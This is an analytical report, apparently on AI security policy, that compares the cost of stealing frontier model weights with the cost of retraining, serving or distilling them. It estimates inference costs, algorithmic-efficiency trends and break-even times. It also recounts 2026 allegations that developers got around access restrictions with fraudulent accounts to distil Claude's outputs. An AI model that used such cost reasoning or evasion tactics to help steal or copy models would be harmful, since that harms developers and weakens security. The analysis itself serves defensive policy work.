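The first rent comes from Dugan and the second from Hyperstack. The last row applies Dugan's price per chip to the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends, according to Northflank, a company that helps others deploy models. NVIDIA publishes set-ups for K3 between these sizes, with 16 to 48 of its own chips. Dugan estimates that even the single server can handle about 40 requests at once if each uses the longest text the model accepts, or about 600 short ones. Renting that server for a year costs less than 0.2% of the $200 million for retraining.

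A closed model might need more hardware than K3. Moonshot trained K3 with its weights rounded to four bits, so it loses nothing by running that way. Most developers train at 16 bits, and compressing such a model to four bits usually makes it somewhat worse. A thief who kept a model of K3's size at 16 bits would need 5.6 terabytes for the weights alone, or perhaps four servers at $1.3 million a year. Other strong models need less hardware than K3. NVIDIA gives a set-up for running DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose files take up about 0.9 terabytes, on a single server of eight H200s.

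The cost per token has not obviously fallen since 2024, when RAND estimated that inference cost less than $5 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output. The comparison is loose, because Moonshot's price includes a margin and K3 is a much newer model. But the extra cost of running a bigger and better model can cancel out the savings from better chips.

### Software, engineers and scaffolding

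RAND named only computing power and the model's architecture as things a thief needs besides the weights. A thief also needs serving software and people who can adapt it.

Other people had already done this work for K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, another serving program, gives a single command that starts the model on eight chips. Hyperstack's engineers got it answering requests on older hardware eleven minutes after they started the software. Dugan explains that this was possible because Moonshot had published custom code for K3's unusual way of keeping track of earlier text, which standard serving software did not handle properly.

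A thief with a closed model would get no such help. Unless he also stole the developer's serving code, his engineers would have to write their own for an architecture they might only partly understand. If this took 20 engineers six months, at the $330,000 per person per year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI developers, it would cost $3.3 million. That would add noticeably to the cost of a $10 million theft but would be small compared with the cost of training. A rival who trains his own model also needs serving software, so both would bear much of this expense.

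AI agents also depend on a harness (or scaffolding), the software around a model that lets it run programs, search files, keep notes and retry after an error. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, says in a blog post that different harnesses can shift scores on coding tests by 10 to 26 points, though a vendor's claim is weak evidence for the exact range. If the effect is anywhere near that large, a thief who runs stolen weights in a poor harness may get a much worse agent than the developer's customers do. But he can start from a public harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, and improve it for his own purposes.

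### Ord's argument about inference

A thief who runs only one or a few copies of the model pays little to run them. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running costs could come to dominate. He was writing soon after OpenAI had shown that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it spent more computation on each answer, and press reports at the time suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. On the evidence he cites, ten times as much inference often improves results as much as three to ten times as much initial training.

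He then considers a scenario in which training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while inference per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that was already falling. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference, which would make up most of the total cost if the thief used the model on the scale that customers use the leading ones.

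An appendix gives the calculation. Leaving out constants, the compute that a model uses over its lifetime is

total ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. A thief avoids the first two terms and pays the third. Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model are N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 10^3. Inference then overtakes the main training run after 10 billion questions. If answers become a hundred times longer, it does so after 100 million.

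Without post-training, a thief avoids a share of the total equal to D ÷ (D + d × I). At 10 billion questions, that share is half with short answers and about 1% with answers a hundred times longer. Training takes about three times as many operations per weight and token as generating text does, and including that factor raises the shares to 75% and 3%.

### What running costs do to the cost gap

If training compute stops growing, the cost of training an equal model (R) falls as chips and methods improve, and the cost gap narrows. More inference leaves the gap unchanged, because it raises the cost of running the model (U) equally for the thief and for a rival who trains an equal model. But as U grows, the ratio of the rival's total cost to the thief's, (R + U) / (S + U), moves towards 1, where S is the cost of stealing the model. With R = $200 million and S = $10 million, the thief saves $190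 million in every row below.

| Running cost (U) | Train and run (R + U) | Steal and run (S + U) | Ratio | Share of total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $201 million | $11 million | 18.3 | 95% |
| $50 million | $250 million | $60 million | 4.2 | 76% |
| $1,000 million | $1,200 million | $1,010 million | 1.2 | 16% |

Theft leaves an actor with a fixed budget more money for inference, and the relative gain is larger when the budget is smaller. Suppose stealing the model costs $10 million and training it costs $200 million. With a budget of $250 million, a thief has $240 million left for inference, while somebody who trains the model has $50 million. With $1.2 billion, the thief has $1.19 billion left and the trainer has $1 billion, so theft buys only 19% more inference. An actor with less than $200 million can't train the model at all and could get it only by stealing it.

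OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows what the upper end might look like. Besides the $5 billion for research compute, which included $500 million for final runs, OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference that year, by Epoch AI's estimates. A thief who stole all of OpenAI's models for $10 million and ran them on the same scale would have spent about 20% less than a rival who repeated only the final runs, and about 70% less than one who repeated all the research. Inference therefore cost more than the final runs, as Ord supposes, but less than the research as a whole.

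### Whether training compute has levelled off

Ord raises the plateau as a possibility but leaves open whether growth in training compute had stopped or only slowed. Later evidence suggests a temporary interruption. At rental prices, GPT-4.5's final training run cost about five times as much as GPT-4's, so training runs did grow beyond GPT-4's level. GPT-5's run was smaller, which fits Ord's scenario better, but Epoch AI expected the dip to last only one generation.

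Open-weight models have kept growing as well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, up from 1 trillion in the K2 models. This is weaker evidence, because a company that is catching up can scale up its training even if the leaders have stopped. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026 is also inconclusive, since it covers inference as well as training. A lasting plateau at GPT-4's level looks unlikely, though a slower rise than before 2024 is possible.

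### Inference spent during training

In Ord's other scenario, developers use the extra inference to train better models instead of to answer customers. A developer could have a reasoning model work on a problem at great length, keep the best solutions, and train the next model to reach them directly.

His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program whose neural network the company DeepMind trained from scratch to play the board game Go. Copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, calling the network thousands of times to search possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days the system had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, because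 training had put part of the benefit of searching into the weights.

Ord doubts that anyone can be sure of repeating this with language models, which might stop improving early or need years of engineering. Developers already use milder versions. For example, reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and DeepSeek trained V3 on a reasoning model's output.

For a thief, this scenario has the opposite effect from a rise in inference at deployment. Suppose a developer moves $300 million of inference from deployment into training, so that R rises from $200 million to $500 million and U falls from $1,000 million to $700 million. Training and running the model still costs $1.2 billion, but the cost gap grows from $190 million to $490 million, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.7. The weights become more worth stealing because the developer has done more of the computation before the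 theft.

### Uses that need little inference

Ord's argument about deployment is strongest for a thief who wants to compete with the developer or supply a whole country. His appendix shows that it matters little to a thief with only a few questions to ask. A single answer would have to be trillions of tokens long to cost about as much as training the model.

An answer of 10 million tokens, 10,000 times the length that Ord takes as typical, would cost $150 at Moonshot's current rate for K3, and 10,000 such answers would cost $1.5 million. A group that wanted help with one weapon, or an intelligence agency looking for flaws in one adversary's software, might need no more than that. If such a thief rented a single eight-chip server for a year, the ratio in the running example would be about 19, compared with 20 if inference were free.

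Some harmful uses require large-scale computing. A government that wants to monitor an entire population's conversations, or keep thousands of agents working around the clock, has to pay for large clusters whether it stole the weights or trained its own model.

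## How fast the cost of reproducing a model falls

In the running example, retraining the model costs $200 million on the day the original developer finishes its training run. Chips and training methods keep improving, so matching the model costs less a year later. How fast they improve determines how long theft stays cheaper than reproduction.

### Cheaper computation and better methods

Hardware price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. For the graphics processors used in machine learning, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 (a factor of 1.4 a year), according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar estimate, a factor of 1.5 a year for computing in general over six decades, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,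 cites about 1.3 from recent work on the price of running AI models.

Price-performance is fairly simple to measure from the speeds and prices of chips sold at different dates. The main complication is that newer chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets them do more operations per second. Pilz and colleagues report that this and other specialisation added up to a further factor of ten. Developers can't repeat that gain indefinitely, because there is a limit to how short the numbers can be.

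Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance with the methods available at the time. It is hard to measure. Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. The developer turns money into operations by buying or renting chips, then turns operations into performance by using training methods. Improvements in the two conversions therefore multiply. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods need only a third as many, the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. Ord uses nearly the same figure, saying that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model has been falling by a factor of about 4 a year.

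### An image classifier and GPT-3

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, or 3.8-fold a year, and better methods and hardware roughly account for the fall. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that better methods halved the compute needed for this task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Multiplying this by 1.4 for yearly hardware improvement gives 3.5.

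The cost has fallen similarly for language models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing power, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If the claim is right, the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 each year.

OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this comparison to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

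### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Ideally, researchers would train models of many sizes with the methods of two different years and compare the compute needed for the same result. This would be very expensive at the size of a frontier model, so most researchers make estimates from models that companies have already released. They need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability, but companies often keep the training compute secret.

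The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to Tadepalli's summary, the paper covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly gives governments a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with newer data and found a range of 1.5 to 64, although the central estimate stayed the same.

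Progress is hard to measure over many years, partly because models soon score close to 100% on any particular benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as that difference grows. Because different models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, they could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. They could then compare an old model with a new one even if the two had no benchmark in common.

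The next step relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability improves with more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this condition and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

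e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold fall. When k is low, extra compute explains less of the observed progress, so the formula attributes more of it to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 to 50 a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

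A simpler approach is to plot compute against time and draw a line. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, did this in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

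The median fall across the score levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. After also considering other research, the MIRI post's author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Several newer estimates are lower. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of the two parts are about 19 months apart, which implies a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates into a figure of 2.5, but gave half the weight to an estimate of how fast inference,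 rather than training, becomes more efficient. That figure therefore reflects the running cost (U) as much as the reproduction cost (R). Epoch AI's best guess, which includes all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, main training run only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (updated) |
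| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (author's overall view) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, shared progress only | About 3.5 times | None given |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates, half of it on inference | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement after a review of the literature | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

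### Why the estimates disagree

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the cost of reproducing a model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

Estimates differ partly because some studies follow typical developers and others follow the most efficient ones. The single set of models that Mertens and colleagues studied can yield nearly the whole range of published estimates, depending on this choice. Their figure of 3.5 times a year describes progress that developers share. They also tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach a fixed low score, 15% after correcting for guessing, on a test called MMLU-Pro. This minimum fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by nearly 8,000 when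 smaller developers were included. If these falls took the whole period from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, to March 2025, they amount to about 6 and about 60 times a year.

The minimum falls faster partly because some developers are much better than others at turning compute into performance. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th. But a model may also appear to set a record because of an error in the data. An early version of the MIRI analysis estimated that the minimum fell about 200-fold a year because the database contained wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

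Fitting a line to only a handful of models can also produce absurd results. At one score level, the MIRI analysis gives a fall of 30,000 times a year. The first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much or less. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. In the discussion below the post, a critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Removing both lowered the author's weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure to use.

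The studies also differ in what they count as an improvement in method. The 2024 paper covers only the main training run, while a benchmark score also reflects post-training. Epoch AI argues that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The differences between their architectures hardly seem large enough to explain that, but since GPT-2 developers have also moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models.

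Estimates of training compute leave out the cost of data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. If a rival saves $100 million of compute by using data that costs $30 million to prepare, R falls by only $70 million. Some of the measured fall in compute may therefore be a shift in spending from chips to data.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, meaning those trained on the outputs of another model, from their main estimate. Including them changed it only from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5. Developers often don't disclose whether they have used distillation, so the exclusion was probably incomplete. The MIRI analysis includes distilled models on the grounds that anyone catching up will use whatever existing models they can.

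Longer answers matter more, because a model that reasons at length can score higher with the same training, and the MIRI analysis uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token, so part of the fall in R came from raising U.

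### Choosing a rate for reproduction cost

The MIRI post distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up progress may be faster, because followers can use the shortcuts that Denain and Wu list.

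R is the cost of matching a model that already exists, so the relevant estimates are those for catch-up. The higher estimates are therefore closer to measuring how fast R falls, but they probably overstate it. The critic of the MIRI post pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, or to have seen some of the questions. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up, and predicted about a 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026, not far from the author's figure of 20.

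For a rival who can draw on everything available, it seems reasonable to estimate that the cost of reproducing a model falls by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of 10. A factor of 3 a year is a cautious estimate that is unlikely to exaggerate how quickly the cost gap closes. None of these figures includes savings from cheaper hardware.

### When reproduction becomes as cheap as theft

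If reproduction gets cheaper at a steady rate, its cost after t years is

R(t) = R₀ ÷ gᵗ

where R₀ is the cost at the start and g is the factor by which it falls each year. To get g, multiply the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency by the yearly improvement in hardware, taken here as 1.4. An improvement of 3 times in methods gives g = 4.2, 6 times gives g = 8.4, and 16 times gives g = 22.4.

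Theft stops being cheaper when R(t) has fallen to the theft cost, S. Setting R₀ ÷ gᵗ equal to S and solving for t gives

t = ln(R₀ ÷ S) ÷ ln(g)

In the running example, R₀ is $200 million and S is $10 million, so R has to fall by a factor of 20 to reach S. Dividing the natural logarithm of 20 (3.0) by that of 4.2 (1.435) gives 2.1 years.

| Yearly improvement in methods | g | R after 1 year | R after 2 years | R after 3 years | Reproduction as cheap as theft after |
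|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | $48 million | $11 million | $2.7 million | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 8.4 | $24 million | $2.8 million | $0.3 million | 1.4 years |
| 16 times | 22.4 | $8.9 million | $0.4 million | $0.02 million | 1.0 year |

The break-even date varies less than the rates do. Raising the rate from 3 to 16 times a year only halves the wait, because the formula uses the logarithm of g. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year, with hardware gains added, puts break-even between eight months and 2.9 years.

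Most of the cost gap closes well before break-even. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it shrinks from $190 million to $38 million in the first year. R halves about every six months at g = 4.2 and every four months at g = 8.4, so if a developer tests a model for half a year before releasing it, retraining may already cost half as much by the time of release.

The break-even time also depends on the starting costs. For a rival who has to repeat a research programme worth $1 billion, it is 3.2 years instead of 2.1 at g = 4.2, provided research gets cheaper at the same rate as the final run. Security spending makes theft harder and also shortens the period during which theft saves money. If the developer raises the cost of theft from $10 million to $100 million, retraining becomes cheaper than theft once its cost has fallen by half, which takes about six months.

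The formula assumes that every part of R falls at the same rate, but staff costs don't fall as compute gets cheaper. At the pay assumed earlier, a team of 20 costs $3.3 million for six months. If a rival needs such a team, the cost of compute has to fall to $6.7 million before retraining is as cheap as theft, which at g = 8.4 moves break-even from 1.4 to 1.6 years. A team of just over 60 for the same six months would cost more than the $10 million cost of theft, so retraining would never become as cheap, even with free compute. Staff costs hardly affect the result in the first year for expensive models, but they may be most of the cost for models that have become cheap to train.

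The cost of theft, S, also changes. A new software flaw could reduce it suddenly, and a move to a better-protected data centre could raise it. The formula holds S constant because nobody has a good estimate of its trend.

### Frontier scale

The measured rates come largely from models well below the frontier. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls in Mertens and colleagues' data concern a score that the best models passed in January 2023. But at the top of the scale, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance, and the leading model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied. The MIRI analysis has the same weakness. At its highest score levels, only one to three models had set an efficiency record, and all came out within about two months.

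Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, but say they lacked the data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this assumption because past improvements have mostly favoured large runs. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An actor with few chips might have to wait for somebody else to find the next one.

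The assumption that all developers are equally good at a given date may also distort the estimates. According to Epoch AI's review, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias a growth rate considerably in either direction. In one case, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the published one.

Extrapolating one year from the current data is reasonable, but the three-year figures in the table's last column of costs are close to guesswork. At g = 8.4, a $200 million model would cost about $340,000 to reproduce after three years, a nearly 600-fold fall. The studies of recent models that support the higher rates cover little more than two years, and the ImageNet classifier took four years to become 200 times cheaper.

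### Equal scores and equal capability

Every estimate of g depends on deciding when two models are equally capable. Researchers treat them as equal if they get the same score on a benchmark or a combination of benchmarks. A developer can raise that score by training for the tests without improving the model much at anything else, so a rival's model may seem equally capable before it is.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with those on benchmarks the laboratories ignore. The models did slightly better on the reported ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of frontier progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. This is mildly reassuring, though it describes the average for models from large developers. One of the unusually cheap models that set the trend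 could still owe its score to preparation for the test.

Average scores also hide differences in particular skills. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A thief who copies the weights gets every ability of the original, including those that no benchmark tests. A rival who trains their own model until its average score matches might still lack the skill that made the original worth stealing, such as finding software flaws, and would have to pay for more training to get it.

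## Retraining from models that already exist

A rival who wants to match a model can build on existing models instead of starting from random weights. They can download an open-weight model and post-train it, or train their own model on a closed model's answers. Many developers do both. Either way, the rival gets part of an expensive training programme without paying for it or breaking in. This weakens premise 4, that no other route to an equal model is nearly as cheap as copying.

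### Post-training an open-weight model

To post-train an open-weight model, a rival needs the weights, some chips, and either examples of good answers or a set of problems with a way to score attempts. The rival doesn't have to do the main training run, collect trillions of tokens of text, or repeat the experiments behind the architecture.

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's published base weights. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that the improved R1 of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, including V3's training. Someone who started from V3's weights could therefore have skipped about 82% of the compute. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, the remaining compute would cost about $1.1 million.

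On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, V3 scores 133 and the May version of R1 scores 142. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. Part of R1's gain comes from its long answers, which make each run more expensive for users (U).

Further training can also cost nearly as much as training the base model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI, against 141 for the K2 of July 2025. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 and 3.0 × 10^24 for K2. If K2.5 started from K2's weights, as seems likely, the additional training would cost about $4.5 million at DeepSeek's price, compared with about $4.8 million for K2 itself.

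These budgets are small by frontier standards because they leave out the cost of training the base model, which somebody else paid for. A rival can match the best closed model by post-training only if someone has released a good enough base model to download.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Originally, the student learned the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains, the term now also covers training on the teacher's finished text, which is what an ordinary customer of a closed model receives. The developer needs a list of questions, access to the teacher and a base model. They avoid paying experts to write worked solutions, and they skip much of the trial and error through which the teacher learned to solve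 the problems.

DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives each model's score on a mathematics competition for US school students (AIME), a collection of competition problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
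|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the largest student for one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $1,200 at DeepSeek's price per operation. Generating the examples would cost about $60,000 at K3's price of $15 per million tokens.

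The base model cost far more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Alibaba trained the 72-billion-weight model of the same family on 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-weight model was trained on as many tokens, its main training run took 4,500 times as much compute as the distillation and would cost about $5.6 million at the same price. The $61,000 covers only the last step, after Alibaba had paid for the base model and DeepSeek for the teacher model.

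The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics but was 9 points behind in science. The smallest solved most of the MATH problems but did little better than guessing on GPQA, which is multiple choice. Small students seem to learn how to work through problems more easily than they learn facts. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones and often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

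On MATH, distillation matched the results of a main training run at least a hundred times larger, while on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI's author takes this difference as a reason not to rely on single benchmarks. For broad capabilities, he guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. One of his examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens.

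In the running example, a three- to sixfold saving would lower the reproduction cost (R) from $200 million to between $33 million and $67 million. Applying this saving on top of the yearly falls in the previous section would be wrong, because some of the models behind those trends were distilled.

Even after distillation, a student model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, argues the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites. Its developer therefore still has to build the practice problems and scoring programs, and pay for the model's attempts at the problems.

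### Claims of large-scale copying in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It called distillation itself a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly.

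MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of the exchanges. Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. At $15 per million, the tokens would cost $1.5 million, much less than the $10 million for theft in the running example.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the company told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

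The US government joined the accusations in July, when Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling American models on a large scale, as The News International reported in *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). He said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some of them stressed K3's technical innovations instead.

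Some evidence comes from outside the companies and governments involved. The Russian news site The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. One would expect this if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's outputs. But conversations with Claude also circulate on the public web, so the result doesn't show where Moonshot got the text or how much it used.

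According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic released Fable in early June, about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Fable's answers could have been useful late in post-training, but they can hardly have shaped the main training run of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could have used older Claude models over a longer period.

Anthropic later published a more detailed accusation, which The Insider reported, citing Bloomberg, in *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* ("Anthropic found 5,380 fake accounts"). According to Anthropic, Moonshot had passed questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in one case, and then trained Kimi on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar conduct. China's commerce ministry had already said such allegations had no factual or legal basis.

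K3's training data therefore probably included text from Claude. The counts of accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders can't check, and the published evidence does not show how much of K3's performance depends on those exchanges. Copying between developers may also go in several directions. Epoch AI mentions analyses of characteristic vocabulary suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. It also mentions suggestions that Anthropic had trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

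### Ordinary access and the limits of weight security

Better protection of Claude's weights would not have stopped the alleged distillation. In every alleged case, the follower obtained the kind of answers that paying customers receive, without taking the weights. A distiller can use the same interface that RAND recommends for customers.

A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, watching for unusual use, or not selling its best models. Unlike securing the weights, these measures also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic has asked governments for help. The software developer and blogger Willison reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

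Stealing the weights still gives a thief more than distillation does, since a distilled model has only some of the original's abilities. The difference is greatest when the developer keeps the model to itself or offers it only to selected customers, because other companies then have no answers to train on and theft is the main shortcut left. An unreleased model is therefore more worth stealing than an equally capable one that anyone can pay to use.

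### How far open models lag behind

Catch-up time is the time between the first model with a capability and another actor's first equal model. For a thief's potential customers and rivals, the most important case is when anyone can download the equal model.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

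Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Epoch AI's main figure is lower because it allows for error in the scores. The team recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because the open model only has to be possibly as good. When the team required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

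The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI matched each one with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

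The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model on cyber tasks even when new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks, though AISI has only a few such networks and so treats this test as weaker evidence.

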